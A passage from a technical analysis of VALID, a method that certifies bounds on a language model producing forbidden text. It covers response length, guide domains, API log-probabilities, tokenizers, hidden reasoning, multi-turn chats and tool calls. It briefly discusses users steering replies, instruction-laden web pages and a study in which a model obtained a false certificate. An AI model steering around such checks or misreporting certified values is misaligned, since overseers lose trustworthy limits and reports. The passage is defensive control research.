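Whether the bound rises or falls with length depends on the sign of k + log₂ ḡ, where ḡ is the guide's geometric mean probability per token. The table gives the bound for k = 2 and one attempt.

| ḡ | k + log₂ ḡ | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.64 | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁹⁹ |
| 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.012 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
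| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 38 | 8.3 × 10⁷ | 3.9 × 10³⁹ |

Even a weak guide gives a strong bound on a long response when the sum is negative, but the bound is uninformative at every length when the sum is positive.

The mean probability can also change within a response. Long texts repeat names and technical terms, which a guide can often predict better after they have appeared several times. Suppose the guide gives the first 100 tokens of a forbidden text a mean probability of 0.2 and the next 400 a mean of 0.3. The bound on the first 100 tokens is 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the bound on all 500 is far above 1. This may happen more with a pretrained guide, because it is better at using earlier text.

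The published tests don't show how common this is, because most of their responses are much shorter than the several hundred tokens chatbots often write. In the medical data, 67% of the legitimate responses and 58% of the forbidden ones had between 15 and 38 tokens.

Emde and colleagues also trained the Shakespeare and news guides on stretches of at most 256 tokens. Such a guide can still score a longer response by predicting each token from the 255 before it. These predictions define a probability distribution over responses, so the theorem applies, but later predictions cannot use information about the subject that appeared only near the beginning.

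### A broader domain

A guide's probabilities sum to one, so a guide that covers more subjects tends to assign less probability to each legitimate response and more to text on neighbouring subjects. If this lowers g_in from 0.05 to 0.04 and raises g_out from 0.01 to 0.02, then with l = 0.1 the bound on the 20-token forbidden response rises from about 10⁻³⁴ to about 10⁻²⁶.

The medical benchmarks give some idea of how many answers the method loses. The guide's training data came from biomedical research, but the MMLU questions also covered subjects such as high-school psychology and college chemistry. The system scored 37% on MMLU at a median constriction ratio of about 10²⁰, and 70% on PubMedQA at an even stricter ratio of 10²¹·⁶. The base model's own mistakes can't explain most of the loss on MMLU, because the same system scored 65% with a looser threshold.

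Covering a broader domain takes more training data. An operator could also train a separate guide for each subject and average their probabilities. The average probability that m guides give a response is at least 1/m of the highest, so averaging adds at most log₂ m bits to the response's total log ratio compared with using the best guide for that response. For ten guides and a 100-token response, that is at most about 0.03 bits per token.

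The average of several guides is a probability distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt, so VALID's theorem still applies. Nobody seems to have tested the idea. Ten guides the size of the medical one would add 23% to the compute for each attempt, and each guide would make some forbidden text more likely.

VALID is a poor fit for a general assistant that has to avoid only a few subjects. The guide model would need training text on almost everything else, and would probably learn to predict most of the language of the forbidden subjects as well.

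### Access to token probabilities

VALID needs the probability with which the model sampled each token. Operators who run an open-weight model themselves can compute this, but companies that sell API access to their models often withhold it.

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", but reports receiving some from GPT-5.1.
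- **Anthropic.** The company has an interface for software written for OpenAI's models. In the Chinese version of its documentation, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the field for log-probabilities is listed as always empty. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface silently ignores most unsupported settings instead of returning an error.
- **Google.** A forum reply to Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, states that Gemini doesn't yet return log-probabilities through Google's equivalent interface. The reply doesn't cover Google's own interface.

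An operator can't replace the base model's missing probability with another model's score, because the base model may have given the response a much higher probability. The only substitute that is always safe is 1, the highest possible probability. The check then becomes an ordinary output filter that accepts y only if 2^(kN) × G(y) is at least 1. Every accepted response has an uninformative bound, and every rejected one has a bound of zero.

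To keep VALID's guarantee, the company that runs the model would have to perform the check itself, using the customer's guide. Software that relies on returned probabilities should stop if any are missing, because a program that treats a missing probability as zero would accept every response.

### Different tokenizers

The base model and the guide may use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Emde and colleagues avoided this problem for Shakespeare and news by using Gemma 2's tokenizer for both models. In one test, Zhang and colleagues paired a Llama base model with a Qwen guide, which has a different vocabulary, but they don't explain how they counted tokens.

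The theorem still applies if the software converts the finished response to text, splits it again with the guide's tokenizer, and uses the guide's probability for the result as G(y). This value depends only on the response. N can be the token count from either tokenizer, but the check and the certificate must use the same count. If one tokenizer produces 20 tokens and the other 22, mixing the counts changes the bound by a factor of 16 when k is 2.

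Several token sequences can produce the same text, so to bound the probability of the text itself, the software must also reject every sequence except the one the base model's tokenizer would produce. Only one bound then applies to each text. This rule also keeps the sum of the guide's probabilities at or below 1, as set-level bounds require.

### Hidden reasoning

If a model writes hidden reasoning r before its answer, the check has to treat r as part of the prompt and use L(y | x, r). The bound then holds for every r, so it also holds on average over the reasoning the model might write.

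For this check, the operator needs the probabilities of the answer's tokens after the reasoning, but doesn't need to read the reasoning itself. Anthropic's 2025 documentation said that its OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't return the model's detailed reasoning. The operator can't run the check through this interface because it doesn't return the token probabilities either.

Scoring the reasoning and the answer together would be worse, because the result would bound only the probability of the answer preceded by one exact piece of reasoning. To bound the probability of the answer itself, the operator would have to add up the bounds for every piece of reasoning that could lead to it.

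Reasoning also adds to the tokens needed for each extra attempt. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, five full attempts take 11,000 tokens. Keeping the first reasoning and resampling only the answer takes 3,000, and the bound still holds. But the reasoning may already contain a draft of the answer, and if it does, most of the new answers will be nearly identical to the rejected one.

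The operator can also turn reasoning off. OpenAI lists "none" among the possible levels of reasoning effort. The operator would have to check whether the interface returns probabilities at that setting and whether the answers are still good enough.

### Conversations of many turns

In a conversation, x is everything the base model receives before its next reply, including earlier messages and any reasoning the software has kept. The operator may not see all of it. OpenAI, for example, has changed how its interface preserves reasoning when a developer edits the start of a conversation. The check still works if the probabilities come from the same computation that produced the reply.

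VALID's guide scores each reply without the preceding conversation, which makes follow-up answers hard to judge. "Half that dose" is a reasonable reply to "And for children?", but a guide trained on complete medical answers may give it a very low probability.

The guide can't read the user's messages without breaking the guarantee, but the operator could show it the system's earlier replies. For m replies y₁ to y_m with N tokens in total, the bounds for the turns multiply:

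P(the system gives exactly these replies) ≤ 2^(kN) × T^m × G(y₁, …, y_m)

The bound holds whatever the user writes, even in response to earlier replies, because its right-hand side doesn't contain the user's messages. However, it covers the whole series of replies and no longer gives a fixed limit for each one. A user could steer the early replies towards text that makes a forbidden reply more likely under the guide.

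VALID and PRISM have no published results for multi-turn conversations. Zhang and colleagues used only the first question and answer from each ShareGPT conversation in their data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies several turns together, but against an attacker who tampers with the training data. Its bounds become tighter over several prompts because the attacker must spread a limited amount of tampering across them. A chatbot user has no such limit and can try again with every message.

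### Tool calls

Some systems let the model call tools, for example to search the web, run a program or send an email. A tool call is a sequence of tokens, so the theorem can bound the probability of any exact call. The software has to score the complete call, including its arguments, before carrying it out. The tool's results then become part of x for the next step. Since the bound holds for every x, it still holds when x includes a web page that an attacker has filled with instructions.

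VALID normally discards a rejected response without consequences, but it can't recall an email that a discarded attempt has already sent. Each tool call therefore needs its own check before it runs, and a sequence of calls has the same factor T^m as a response in segments. Text that a tool sends directly to the user has no probability under the base model, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The text of a tool call may not show its effects. "Run report.py" can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the file contains when it runs, but the call's certificate is the same in both cases. An operator who wants to limit effects has to restrict what the tool can do or check the result outside the language model.

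In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), a model proposes an engineering design through tool calls, and a separate engine calculates the certified quantity from fixed inputs. When the model could supply that quantity itself, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters obtained a false certificate in one of 25 cases. When the engine calculated it, neither Llama nor Gemini obtained any. Llama completed only 33 of 50 achievable designs, compared with 44 for Gemini. It often failed because it acknowledged the engine's correction in prose but didn't submit a new tool call.
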